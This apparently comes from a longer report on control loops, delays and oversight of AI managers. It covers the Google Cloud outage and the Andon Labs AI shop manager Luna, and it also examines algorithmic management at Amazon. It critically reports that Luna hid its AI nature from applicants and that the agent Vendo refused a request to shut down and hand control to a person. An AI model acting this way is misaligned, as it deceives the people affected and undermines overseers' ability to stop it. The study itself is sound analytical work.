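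This works only if the lower controller is faster. If the upper controller raised the target air temperature and checked the result before the air had warmed, it would detect too little change and raise the target again. The dryer would then overheat once both increases took effect. Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recommend that the lower loop respond at least four times as fast as the upper one, and typically four to ten times. *Five Rules*, a guide to tuning controllers, puts the minimum at five times.

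These rules of thumb come from equipment whose response engineers can measure, so they are only a rough guide for organisations. They also compare how quickly the two loops respond, not how often the controllers read their instruments, so a manager can check reports every minute without breaking the rules, as long as it changes its orders slowly.

Slow upper levels can also work with less detail. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains why with an imaginary building. The outside walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures are very uneven at first. After several hours the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the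 short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate.

A manager that reads plant averages just after changing an order can miss local extremes, because the averages describe the plant well only once the level below has settled. Similarly, a single thermometer could miss a very hot cubicle until the room's temperature has evened out.

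Simon noted that near decomposability is a strong condition, though he thought it common in nature and in organisations, where people mostly deal with colleagues in their own department. Teams of AI agents may not meet it. The agents that rewrote Bun did not meet it at first, because they all shared one copy of the code.

### Hasty managers and slow overseers

Timing problems can arise between an AI manager and the operations below it, or between the manager and the human overseers above it. In the first case, the manager may revise its orders before it gets feedback on the earlier ones. If it reassigns inspection crews every hour and a typical job takes three days, it will have reassigned each crew 72 times before it could get feedback on whether the first assignment worked. To fix this, the manager has to change its orders less often or get quicker feedback. Faster human overseers would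 not solve the problem.

The people overseeing an AI manager may react too slowly to its mistakes. This is dangerous when the manager can do serious harm before they notice and respond. Slowness is not always a fault, and the upper controller in the dryer is supposed to be slow. But a manager that grants 50 work permits an hour under a faulty rule can grant 8,400 in a week, so a weekly review would come too late. Similarly, an AI developer that reads its agents' logs only after they have acted may find a mistake too late to prevent harm. The overseers need to review the manager more often or limit what it can do between reviews. Making the manager revise its rule less often would not help, and could keep the faulty rule in force for longer.

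Leveson treats time lags as a normal part of every control loop. Her example is safety standards, which can take years to change and may fall behind the technology. She writes that a common response is to give more responsibility to lower levels, which get their information sooner. For instance, a technician who can stop a job doesn't have to wait for the weekly review.

A control structure can also fail when its parts change at different speeds. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The fighter pilots had orders to switch to an older radio mode for certain types of friendly aircraft, but the list left out Black Hawks. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend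 on it do not. An AI manager that revised working methods every day could similarly outpace training courses and safety checks that people update once a year.

### How much correction a delay allows

A simple model shows how little a manager gains from deciding quickly when its reports are slow:

x(k + 1) = x(k) − g x(k − d).

Here k counts the manager's decisions and x is the deviation from the target. At each decision, the manager corrects a fraction g of the reported deviation, using a report that is d decisions old.

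Suppose a plant suddenly needs 100 more hours of inspection a week than it has. The manager decides weekly, its reports are a week old (d = 1), and it tries to correct the whole shortfall at once (g = 1). In week 1 it learns of the shortfall and adds 100 hours, which fixes the problem by week 2. But the report it reads in week 2 describes week 1, when the plant was still short, so it adds another 100. The plant now has 100 hours too many, and the manager will later cut too many for the same reason.

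The table shows the shortfall in hours for different values of g. A negative number means the plant has more hours than it needs.

| Share corrected (g) | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 31 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −25 | −25 | −13 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 |

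The deviation dies away only if

0 < g < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, credit this condition to Levin and May, who published it in 1976 in slightly different notation. The upper limit is the value of g at which the deviation swings forever without growing or shrinking. Putting a steady wave, cos(ωk), into the equation gives ω = π/(2d + 1) and the limit g = 2 sin(ω/2). A full swing takes 4d + 2 decisions, or six weeks for the weekly manager, as the row for g = 1 shows.

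If the reports are still a week old but the manager decides every hour, d rises to 168, the number of decisions made in a week.

| Manager decides | Delay in decisions (d) | Limit on g | Limit summed over a week | Limit without overshoot, summed over a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Daily | 7 | 0.21 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| Hourly | 168 | 0.0093 | 1.57 | 0.37 |
| Every minute | 10,080 | 0.00016 | 1.57 | 0.37 |

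The hourly manager decides 168 times as often as the weekly one, but the total correction it can safely make in a week is only about 1.6, compared with 1 for the weekly manager. Deciding every minute adds almost nothing, because the total can never exceed π/2. Halving the delay would roughly double the correction a fast manager can make, so a plant in this position should spend its money on quicker reports.

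A value of g just below the limit still produces many swings before the plant settles. The last column uses a stricter limit, d^d/(d + 1)^(d + 1), from *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009). If g is below this stricter limit, the plant returns to its target after a single disturbance without overshooting. Under this limit, the weekly manager can correct a quarter of the reported shortfall at each decision.

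A correction that looks cautious can be far too large when a manager decides faster than feedback arrives. If the hourly manager responds to a reported shortfall of 100 hours by adding 10% of it at each decision, it has added enough after ten decisions. But its reports still show the full shortfall for almost another week, so it keeps adding ten hours at a time. By the time the first improvement appears in its reports, it has added about 1,700 hours.

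A manager that kept track of its own orders could add 100 hours once, then subtract them from the reported shortfall until the reports included them. Leveson says that control algorithms need this kind of prediction when feedback is late, and may have to act on a forecast without waiting for a reading. The limits in the table apply only to a manager that reacts to each report as if it described the present.

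An AI manager could make such predictions if its past orders are still in its context, but the predictions depend on its process model. If new inspectors get through only half the work it expects, it can't learn this until the reports arrive, no matter how many decisions it makes in the meantime. The calculation also favors the manager by assuming that the delay is fixed and that people carry out orders exactly.

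### Output in seconds and injuries in weeks

Many managers receive feedback at several speeds. For example, an AI manager that sets the pace of work in a warehouse might record each parcel within seconds of it leaving, while strain injuries take six weeks to develop and reach its records. Its adjustments to the pace are safe for output, because it soon receives data on whether more parcels go out. But the same adjustments also affect injuries, and it has no data yet on that effect.

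Suppose injuries start to appear six weeks after the pace increase that causes them. If the manager raises the pace by 1% a day because output keeps improving, people will be working 52% faster by the time the first injuries appear. Until then, an empty injury record is no evidence that the new pace is safe. Even if the manager freezes the pace as soon as it sees those injuries, injuries from the later increases will keep appearing for another six weeks.

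With a delay of six weeks, a manager that relies on injury reports and adjusts the pace of work every hour can correct at most about 26% of the reported excess per week before the pace starts to swing out of control. The model treats too slow a pace as being just as bad as too fast a pace, but slowing down too much is much safer for the workers. The manager could therefore cut the pace at once rather than gradually, accept the lost output, and wait before raising it again.

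Faster signals can help if they are closely related to the harm. Leveson makes this point about drinking water, where a chlorine reading quickly indicates contamination and a laboratory sample is slower but more accurate. In a warehouse, complaints of pain might serve as the quick signal. A quick but irrelevant signal can be worse than none, as the injury rate was at Texas City.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

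Ordinary software in Google's cloud services, with no AI manager, once spread a command faster than anyone could see its effects. These services check every incoming request against policies, such as limits on how much each customer may use. The program that does this, Service Control, runs separately in each region but reads policy data that Google copies to all regions almost instantly.

In late May 2025 Google added a new kind of policy check to Service Control. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers released the code region by region without problems, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. On 12 June a policy with blank fields arrived, reached every region within seconds, and crashed Service Control in all of them.

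Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes, they had used an emergency switch to turn off the faulty check everywhere. No human team could have done much better, because the data spread in seconds and every region failed before anyone could learn from the first failure.

The outage also disrupted feedback about the outage itself. Google's public status page depended on the services that had failed, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

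Undoing the command caused further trouble in some larger regions, where so many parts of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. One region in the central United States took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, and engineers had to slow the restarts before it did. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), which collects Google's updates, shows the last affected product recovering about seven and a half hours after the outage began.

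In Simon's terms, Google had built walls between its regions for new code but not for policy data. It has since promised to spread such data in stages, with enough time to detect problems. This failure was easy to detect because the program crashed as soon as it read the blank fields. Pausing for a few minutes after the first region would probably have confined the outage there. An order that slowly exhausted people or wore out pumps would need a much longer pause.

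### Staged release, rate limits and waiting periods

A staged release sends an order to a few sites first and extends it to others only after its effects at those sites are known. This limits how many people or machines a bad order can reach. It works best for failures that happen quickly and almost every time. The trial also has to include the conditions that trigger the failure, and Google's release of the new code did not include them.

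A trial can easily miss rare accidents. If an order gives each site a 5% chance of a serious accident during the trial period, a trial at one site will have no serious accidents 95% of the time, and a trial at four sites will have none 81% of the time. A company with hundreds of sites could then extend the order to all of them and have many accidents. Whoever runs such a trial needs to look for earlier warning signs, such as skipped checks or worn parts.

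A rate limit caps how much a manager can change in a given time. The cap has to apply to the total change over the whole feedback delay, because a cap on each decision does little to restrain a manager that makes thousands of them. The warehouse manager never raised the pace by more than 1% at a time. A limit of 2% over any six-week period would have kept the increase small until the first injury reports arrived.

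Under a waiting period, a manager cannot make a second change until feedback on the first has arrived. In the inspection example, the weekly manager with g = 1 swings forever between too few hours and too many. If it skips one decision after each correction, it adds 100 hours, waits for a report that includes them, sees no shortfall and stops. A manager that decides less often can make larger corrections, provided it knows roughly what an order will do. Waiting also makes it easier to tell which change caused which effect, so even if software can draft a rule in 20 minutes, a regulator cannot safely revise the rule that often.

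All three measures also slow down good orders. If a better inspection method would prevent one injury per plant per month, a company that tries it at one plant for six weeks before extending it to 19 others fails to prevent about 26 injuries. The delay may still be worthwhile if the method could turn out to be dangerous, but the company should take those injuries into account. Google copied policy data everywhere at once because limits on a customer's total use apply across all regions.

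### Exceptions for emergencies

A delay that protects people in normal conditions can harm them in an emergency. At Walkerton, a waiting period on boil-water notices would have made the outbreak worse. Designers therefore need to allow exceptions, and each exception gives an AI manager a way to bypass the delay.

One option is to let orders that stop work take effect immediately and delay those that start it or speed it up. This suits the warehouse, where a sudden slowdown only reduces output. It is less reliable in a chemical plant, where stopping something can be dangerous. At Shell Moerdijk, the automatic closing of a gas outlet helped cause the explosion. An order to stop work could also halt a safety check, such as a relief valve test.

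Google's emergency switch suggests a narrower exception. Engineers had prepared it in advance, and it only turned off one particular check, so the company could send it to every region in about 15 minutes once it was ready to send. A plant could likewise prepare and test a short list of emergency orders in advance, and keep the normal delays on all other orders. The database overload shows that the tests should cover every site obeying an order at once and every site restarting at once.

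Designers must also decide what happens when a check stops working. Google now wants its policy checks to "fail open", so that requests go through if the check crashes. This is sensible for limits on computer use, where a few excess requests do little harm, but if a plant's permit system failed open, technicians could open pumps that nobody had drained.

If the AI manager can declare an emergency itself, a wrong process model could lead it to lift its own limits when they are most needed. Requiring a person to approve each exception instead means the manager can respond no faster than that person. Letting on-site technicians and operators stop a job avoids part of this problem, because they can often see a leak or an injury before it is reported.

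## Humans working under AI managers

Much of the engineering research on people and automation assumes that the person is in charge. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it work and intervenes when something goes wrong. A refinery operator, for example, sets a target temperature, watches the automatic valves and takes over by hand if the temperature keeps rising. When an AI is the manager, it sets the goals, watches and intervenes, and people carry out the work.

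### What changes when the person is below

A human supervisor usually knows more about the wider situation than the machine does. A refinery operator may know that a crew is welding nearby, while the valve controller has only a temperature reading. With an AI maintenance planner this can be reversed, because the planner has job records from the whole plant, while a technician may see only one pump and one permit. When an order looks wrong to her, she can't easily tell whether the planner has made a mistake or has information she lacks. If the order is to leave a leaking pump running, the planner may have missed the leak, or the standby pump may be broken. A careful technician could reasonably obey in either case. If the order included its reason, she could check it, and she might know that the standby pump returned to service that morning.

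Workers' power to stop a job also changes under an AI manager. An operator who distrusts automatic valves can switch them to manual control. A technician can refuse an AI planner's instruction to open a pump, but the planner may then send another crew who don't know why she refused. Many hazardous workplaces give everyone stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks dangerous without being punished. Giving the best shifts to whoever finishes the most jobs weakens that right, because each refusal hurts a worker's chance of a good shift even though nobody chose to punish her.

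An AI manager may also receive conflicting reports. If a technician says a pump is full and the sensor shows that it is empty, the manager can't go and look, as a human operator could, so it has to choose which to believe. Neither choice is always safe. At Texas City the instrument was wrong, and at Walkerton health officials believed a manager who was lying to them. An AI manager that always trusted the sensor might also rate the technician as unreliable and give her next warning less weight. It would be safer to hold the job until a second person has looked at the pump.

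Much of what experienced workers know is tacit, meaning they use it without ever writing it down. Under an AI planner, technicians would keep learning how a failing pump sounds, but the planner would have that information only if somebody reported it. Technicians would also get less practice at deciding which of 20 failing pumps matters most, and new recruits might never learn how. The loss of planning skill would matter mainly when the planner failed and people had to take over.

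### Andon Market

Andon Market, in San Francisco, is a small example of people working under an AI manager. Andon Labs opened the shop in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

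Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, describes the agent's powers. Luna wrote that it changed staff schedules and ordered goods without human approval, and that it referred broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", apparently its overseers at Andon Labs. It said it could "technically" fire people, but would first try to work with anyone who performed badly. The post is weak evidence of how independently Luna worked, because an AI's account of its own work can be wrong.

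Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in a job listing would confuse people and deter good candidates. Its goal of filling the vacancy therefore gave it a reason not to disclose, so an employer that wants disclosure has to require it as a separate constraint. Disclosure also matters for safety, because applicants who don't know that their manager is software can't ask who will overrule it when it is wrong, or what to do when it is offline.

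The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in. In STPA's terms, it failed to provide a control action because it had lost part of its process model. A shop can recover from this with a few phone calls, but the same failure at a plant could leave a reactor unmonitored.

In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Andon Labs is also a controller above Luna. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told reporters that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, although he describes its businesses as having no human decision-makers.

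### A forgotten rule and a dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked it whether the shop had basic workplace rules. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the attendance policy said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then stopped applying the policy. Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The effect resembles the loss of rules in compaction experiments, although the cause may have been different.

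One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. In an exchange apparently about that morning, the employee promised to arrive at about 10:45, and Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

Luna had feedback in the form of clock-in records, but no rule requiring it to add up the late arrivals. Excusing one late arrival on a quiet morning is reasonable, as deferring one valve test can be. TechFeed, a Japanese news site summarising a report by The Decoder, says that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

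Andon Labs eventually stepped in. Luna's position changed twice as people gave it more information:

| What Luna was working from | What it did |
|---|---|
| The employee's messages, without the handbook | Excused the lateness |
| The handbook, after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory | Proposed a documented verbal warning, since it had no earlier formal step on file |
| The handbook, plus a statement from Andon Labs that formal conversations had already taken place | Recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative |

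Luna advised giving the news in a conversation, which meant that a person had to deliver it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company announced the dismissal on 14 August and called it the first dismissal by an AI boss that it knew of.

News reports disagree about the earlier warnings. Mint reports that Luna at first excused every incident and gave no warnings, while The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Either Luna gave the warnings and lost the record of them, or somebody else gave them and Luna never received the record. Either way, its process model lacked the fact that decided its recommendation. Because a statement from a higher level was enough to change the outcome, a false statement might have changed it too. An AI manager that recommends dismissals should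 therefore check such statements against dated records and the employee's account.

The headlines overstated Luna's part in the decision to fire the employee. When Andon Labs asked Luna to review the case, it told Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", which is a leading question. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the people behind the project had led Luna to its answer. The company acknowledged that it had needed to remind Luna to act. The case shows that an agent can apply a rule to an employee's record and decide on a penalty when people give it both, but it is poor evidence that the agent would have done so unprompted.

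Petersson said a human boss would have fired this employee much sooner. Luna was lenient in other cases too, as was Mona, an agent that runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm. TechFeed reported that the two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law.

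That last approval shows how leniency can become a safety problem. An agent that agrees to most requests may be pleasant to work for in a shop, but in a chemical plant it might let a tired technician take another night shift or accept a plausible excuse for a skipped pressure test. People who worry about AI managers often imagine them as too harsh, and Petersson fears that newer models will be more ruthless. The constraints on an AI manager should cover both excessive harshness and excessive leniency.

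### The same decisions with other models

Andon Labs gave the case to seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for agreeing too readily with users, recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs when the company tested it later.

Three replays provide little evidence about any single model. A model that recommended dismissal half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of recommending it in all three. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right, as the search for a replacement illustrates.

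Luna favored hiring a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview. The candidate had also changed jobs often, which the models treated as a sign of broad experience. The models recommended hiring the candidate in all 21 replays. After Andon Labs reminded them of the problems with the dismissed employee, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the candidate's referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift anyway and then recommended hiring again. The models also recommended hiring at this point in 17 of 21 replays.

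Andon Labs insisted on at least one confirmed reference, and none came, so the candidate didn't get the job. A second AI model would have been a poor check on this decision, since all seven models made the same initial recommendation. The rule worked because it required evidence from outside the conversation. People above Luna set the rule, and the shop staff had no part in it.

### Refusing orders and stopping work

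Luna's subordinates could easily ignore it. The employee it later dismissed once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. On another day the employee sent a message about leaving for a nearby store. Luna ordered the employee to stop, because nobody else was working and customers might be inside, but the front-door camera then showed the shop open and empty.

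In these two cases the freedom to disobey did not protect anyone from a bad order. Luna's instruction to stay was sensible, but the employee disobeyed it, using the same local discretion that can stop bad orders. Luna had no way to enforce the instruction and could only record the incident as further support for a dismissal that Andon Labs had already approved.

The instruction still had a flaw that could be serious in other situations. Without knowing why the employee was leaving, Luna told them to come back first and explain afterwards, and wrote that no reason was good enough to leave the shop unattended. Somebody who smells gas or feels chest pain has to leave at once, and the same order would then be an unsafe control action. A manager that has only partial information about a situation should include exceptions for emergencies in its orders.

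In June the shop had the opposite problem, an employee who was willing to act but lacked the authority. John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee couldn't accept cash, card or online payment because nobody had authorised the staff to take money. The sale took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

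The employee at Andon Market had been hired for retail experience, understood the problem and was well able to sell a mug, but all the authority belonged to an AI manager that wasn't running. In a plant designed this way, a technician could see the pressure rising in a vessel but need the planner's permission to shut it down. Designers should therefore decide in advance which of the AI manager's powers pass to people when it goes offline, and have the staff practise using them.

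Somebody also has to be able to stop the AI manager. Before a conference, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies. One forged a letter on hotel stationery to get a request approved, and Vendo rejected it. Another told Vendo to shut down and hand control to a human, and it refused. Refusing strangers is partly good, because anyone could sabotage a manager that gave up control on request. But if an agent treats every such request as a trick, the people who see the danger first can't stop the agent. There should be a way to stop it without its agreement, for example a switch that cuts off its access to its tools.

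The workers in Stockholm had more success correcting their manager. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff began displaying Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

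The baristas knew their equipment better than Mona did, and they stopped a dangerous use of the oven. They did not stop the purchases, because Mona dealt with suppliers directly and the staff learned of its mistakes only when boxes arrived. Their corrections evidently did not prevent similar errors, since the shelf kept filling up. An employer could use their knowledge by showing them unusual orders before the money is spent.

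### Whether people catch their AI manager's errors

There are two opposing predictions about people in this position. One is that they will catch an AI manager's errors, because they are on site and can see things it can't. The other is that they will lose the standing or the skill to do so. The predictions are partly about different things. To stop a bad order, a worker has to notice that it is bad, then object or refuse, and the objection has to take effect. If the chances of these steps are n, s and h, each given that the previous step happened, workers stop a share of bad orders equal to

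n × s × h.

If each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, workers stop about 51% of bad orders. If objections take effect only 10% of the time, the share falls to about 6%, and it can't exceed 10% however observant the workers are.

Andon Labs' two businesses support the first prediction about noticing errors. The baristas recognised the errors with the eggs and tomatoes at once, probably because the mistakes were physical and obvious. A worker would find it much harder to spot a wrong inspection interval, which causes no visible trouble for three years.

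There is less evidence on whether employees object to an AI manager's orders. When Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, 999 of them were put up for sale in the shop. Luna has no body, so an employee presumably put them on display. Following a silly but harmless order doesn't show that an employee would follow a dangerous one.

The staff don't seem to have been in awe of Luna either. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes a part-time employee who called the job the easiest he had ever had and his manager "a damn near non-entity". He considered the dismissed colleague unreliable, and was more worried that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable than about the firing. He had reason to worry, since NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months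 later. A worker with this attitude is unlikely to follow a dangerous order out of respect, but he may also see little point in reporting problems to his manager.

Staff at Andon Market could refuse the AI manager's instructions at unusually little risk. They had guaranteed pay and a human employer behind the AI, and one of them disregarded instructions for some time before losing the job. Refusal is riskier for a driver or courier whose next job depends on the software that gave the order. People in an ordinary company would therefore probably refuse an AI manager less freely than the shop's staff did.

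The second prediction is right about standing in at least one case, the sale of the mugs, where the employee's knowledge had no effect because the job came with no authority. Whoever set up the shop chose this arrangement and could have fixed it by giving the staff a card reader and permission to use it. Loss of skill is slower, and the experiment provides little evidence about it because the shop had been open for less than five months when the dismissal became public, and Luna had hired people who already knew retail work. Skills might decline only after years, or with a generation that has never planned its own work.

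Staff at Andon Labs, who supervised Luna, caught its most important errors. They noticed that it had stopped applying its own policy, and they blocked the weak candidate. They had access to its logs, authority over its decisions and a professional interest in finding its failures. A company that installed an AI manager to save on supervision might have nobody in that role. It would then depend on the workers under the AI to catch such errors, which the workers under Luna did not do.

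A proper test of obedience would need dangerous orders that look routine. Researchers could put trained technicians in a simulated plant and give them the same unsafe instruction from a human manager and from an AI manager. They could vary whether the technicians have their own pressure reading, whether their pay depends on finishing, and whether a refusal ends the job or just passes it to someone else. They would also have to mix in safe orders, because otherwise a group that refused everything would get a perfect score. To measure loss of skill, the researchers could have one group follow the AI's plans for a year while another kept making its own. They would then switch the AI off and compare how well the two groups ran the plant.

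## What algorithmic management of workers shows

Andon Market is one small shop, but older software has directed much larger workforces for years. Algorithmic management is software that assigns, paces, monitors, evaluates, pays or disciplines workers. Warehouses and delivery companies have the longest record of automated managerial control over people, and enough injuries to study. The software in these studies mostly applies formulas and scoring rules, without a language model. It also works alongside pay schemes, heavy workloads and human managers, so a high injury rate alone doesn't show how much harm the software did.

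### The loop in a warehouse and in a delivery app

The fullest account of algorithmic management in warehouses is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Staff held 135 interviews with current and former workers and obtained 285 documents from the company. The workers chose to come forward, so the report is better evidence of how the system works than of how common their experiences are.

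At many workstations, software logs every item a worker scans. It tracks the items handled per hour (the "rate"), the seconds between scans and the minutes without activity. Workers on one packing machine said they had to finish 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds for nine working hours. Some screens show workers their own figures throughout the shift, and managers can send them messages about how they rank.

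Amazon compares each worker with others doing the same job in the same warehouse, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. In its published reply to the report, Amazon says its expectations reflect what the team at a site is achieving, so the vast majority of workers can meet them. But this comparison puts no upper limit on the expected rate. If everyone works faster to escape the slowest 5%, there is still a slowest 5%, and the expected rate may have risen. In 2020 the system flagged only people working at half the expected rate or less, which would have weakened this effect. The Senate HELP Committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

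Delivery and ride-hailing apps control workers mainly through offers of work. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people in India's gig economy. The apps distribute orders, set pay and incentives, and rate performance, often by rules that workers can't see. Some workers had lost money because traffic delayed them. Human Rights Watch, which is urging EU governments to adopt the Platform Work Directive into national law, reports that bonuses and ratings pushed some gig workers to accept unsafe jobs.

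| Part of the loop | Amazon warehouse | Delivery or ride-hailing app |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Items per hour, seconds between scans, idle time, errors | Location, identity checks, ratings |
| Target | A rate that depends on what others at the site achieve | Bonuses and ratings, often with hidden rules |
| Orders | Workstation screen, handheld scanner, human manager | Offers of jobs through the app |
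| Penalties | Written warnings that can lead to dismissal | Lost pay or bonuses, deactivated accounts |
| Reports of injuries | First-aid staff, injury records, a hazard-reporting app | Chat support, often with no sick pay or compensation claim |

The last row matters most for safety. If a courier falls off a bicycle and cannot claim compensation, the company may have no record of the injury, and its software may show only a late order. A warehouse injury can also look like poor performance. One worker who hurt his shoulder told the Senate HELP Committee that his rate fell from 212 picks an hour to 55. A system that tracked only his rate could have warned him for being slow.

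Official records also leave out some injuries, because American employers only have to report those that need more than first aid. The Senate HELP Committee accuses Amazon's first-aid centres of delaying referrals to outside doctors, which would keep injuries out of those records. Amazon denies this and says that a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors. It also says it acted on more than 200,000 reports and suggestions that workers sent through its hazard app in 2023. The app gives workers a way to send safety feedback, but that doesn't show that their reports affect the expected rate.

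### Human managers inside the loop

Warehouse software rarely manages workers without human help. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) report on a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, for which they read the workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. They found that the tracking system's records often differed from the work people had done, and that someone had to resolve the difference.

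In one disciplinary record in the Senate report, for example, software logged 48 minutes of unexplained idle time for an employee, who said it came from several trips to the toilet. The manager decided to excuse 14 minutes for walking there and back and to issue a written warning for the other 34.

Managers are under pressure too. At several warehouses, software lists the slowest workers for junior managers to audit, and one such manager told the Senate HELP Committee that her superiors confronted her if she didn't audit them. When Amazon paused penalties for slow work in March 2020, managers wrote more people up for behaviour, attendance and safety instead, so turning off one automatic penalty evidently did not remove the pressure to discipline workers.

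Workers also change the data. Cheon and Erickson describe "tricks" that people use to resist the tracking system, and compare them with the games that factory workers once invented to beat their quotas. Those games made dull work more satisfying and raised output for the employer. In a warehouse, a trick that makes the record look better makes the system's process model less accurate, and anyone who relies on the record may set the next target too high.

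The gig workers Kumar and Narayanan interviewed in India believed that people were making decisions that algorithms actually made. Interviews therefore call for caution, since a worker who blames "the algorithm" or "the manager" may not know which one made the decision. Neither study compared its workers with similar people doing the same job without the software, so neither can isolate the software's effect. The studies are more useful for showing where people take part in the control loop.

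### Pace and injury at Amazon

Early in the pandemic, the injury rate in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below its 2019 level. The company began an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. According to the Senate HELP Committee, analysts used more than 4 million data points on the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and examined 42 possible influences on injuries. They found more injuries where people worked faster. They also credited part of the fall to two temporary policies, a pause in penalties for slow work and a large increase in time off.

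In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. The analysts suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were responsible. The injury could also have come first, if a worker slowed down because of a sore back, got a warning and reported the injury later.

The pandemic was a poor experiment because so much changed at once. Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March, allowed unlimited unpaid time off, and paused the warnings about two weeks later. Time off may also reduce reports of injuries more than injuries themselves, since a worker with a sore back can rest at home without visiting the first-aid centre. A better test would have been to turn off the penalties in randomly chosen warehouses without changing pay, staffing or time off. The Soteria team suggested turning the penalties on and off, but Amazon's leaders did not approve.

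The leaders asked for ways to reduce injuries that would not slow the work. The analysts then looked for the fastest pace that would keep injuries below a threshold. In symbols, the problem was to

maximise r subject to I(r) ≤ I₀,

where r is the rate, I(r) is the likelihood of injury at that rate and I₀ is the highest likelihood the company will accept. A manager with this goal converts safety improvements into speed. If a better workstation makes every rate safer, the manager can raise r until the risk returns to I₀.

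The analysts calculated that workers who pick items from shelves brought to them by robots could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries. This would have required Amazon to fill every job and offer over seven times as much unpaid time off, among other changes. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that the company adopted this plan.

Job rotation had a more encouraging result in a 2021 trial at a Washington State warehouse. When pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift in another job, their musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, nerves and similar tissues) halved. The average picking rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, then rose above its starting level. The trial covered one site for about three months, and it changed the mix of tasks without testing the tracking software. Still, it suggests that a system that allocates work could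 prevent injuries by varying each worker's tasks.

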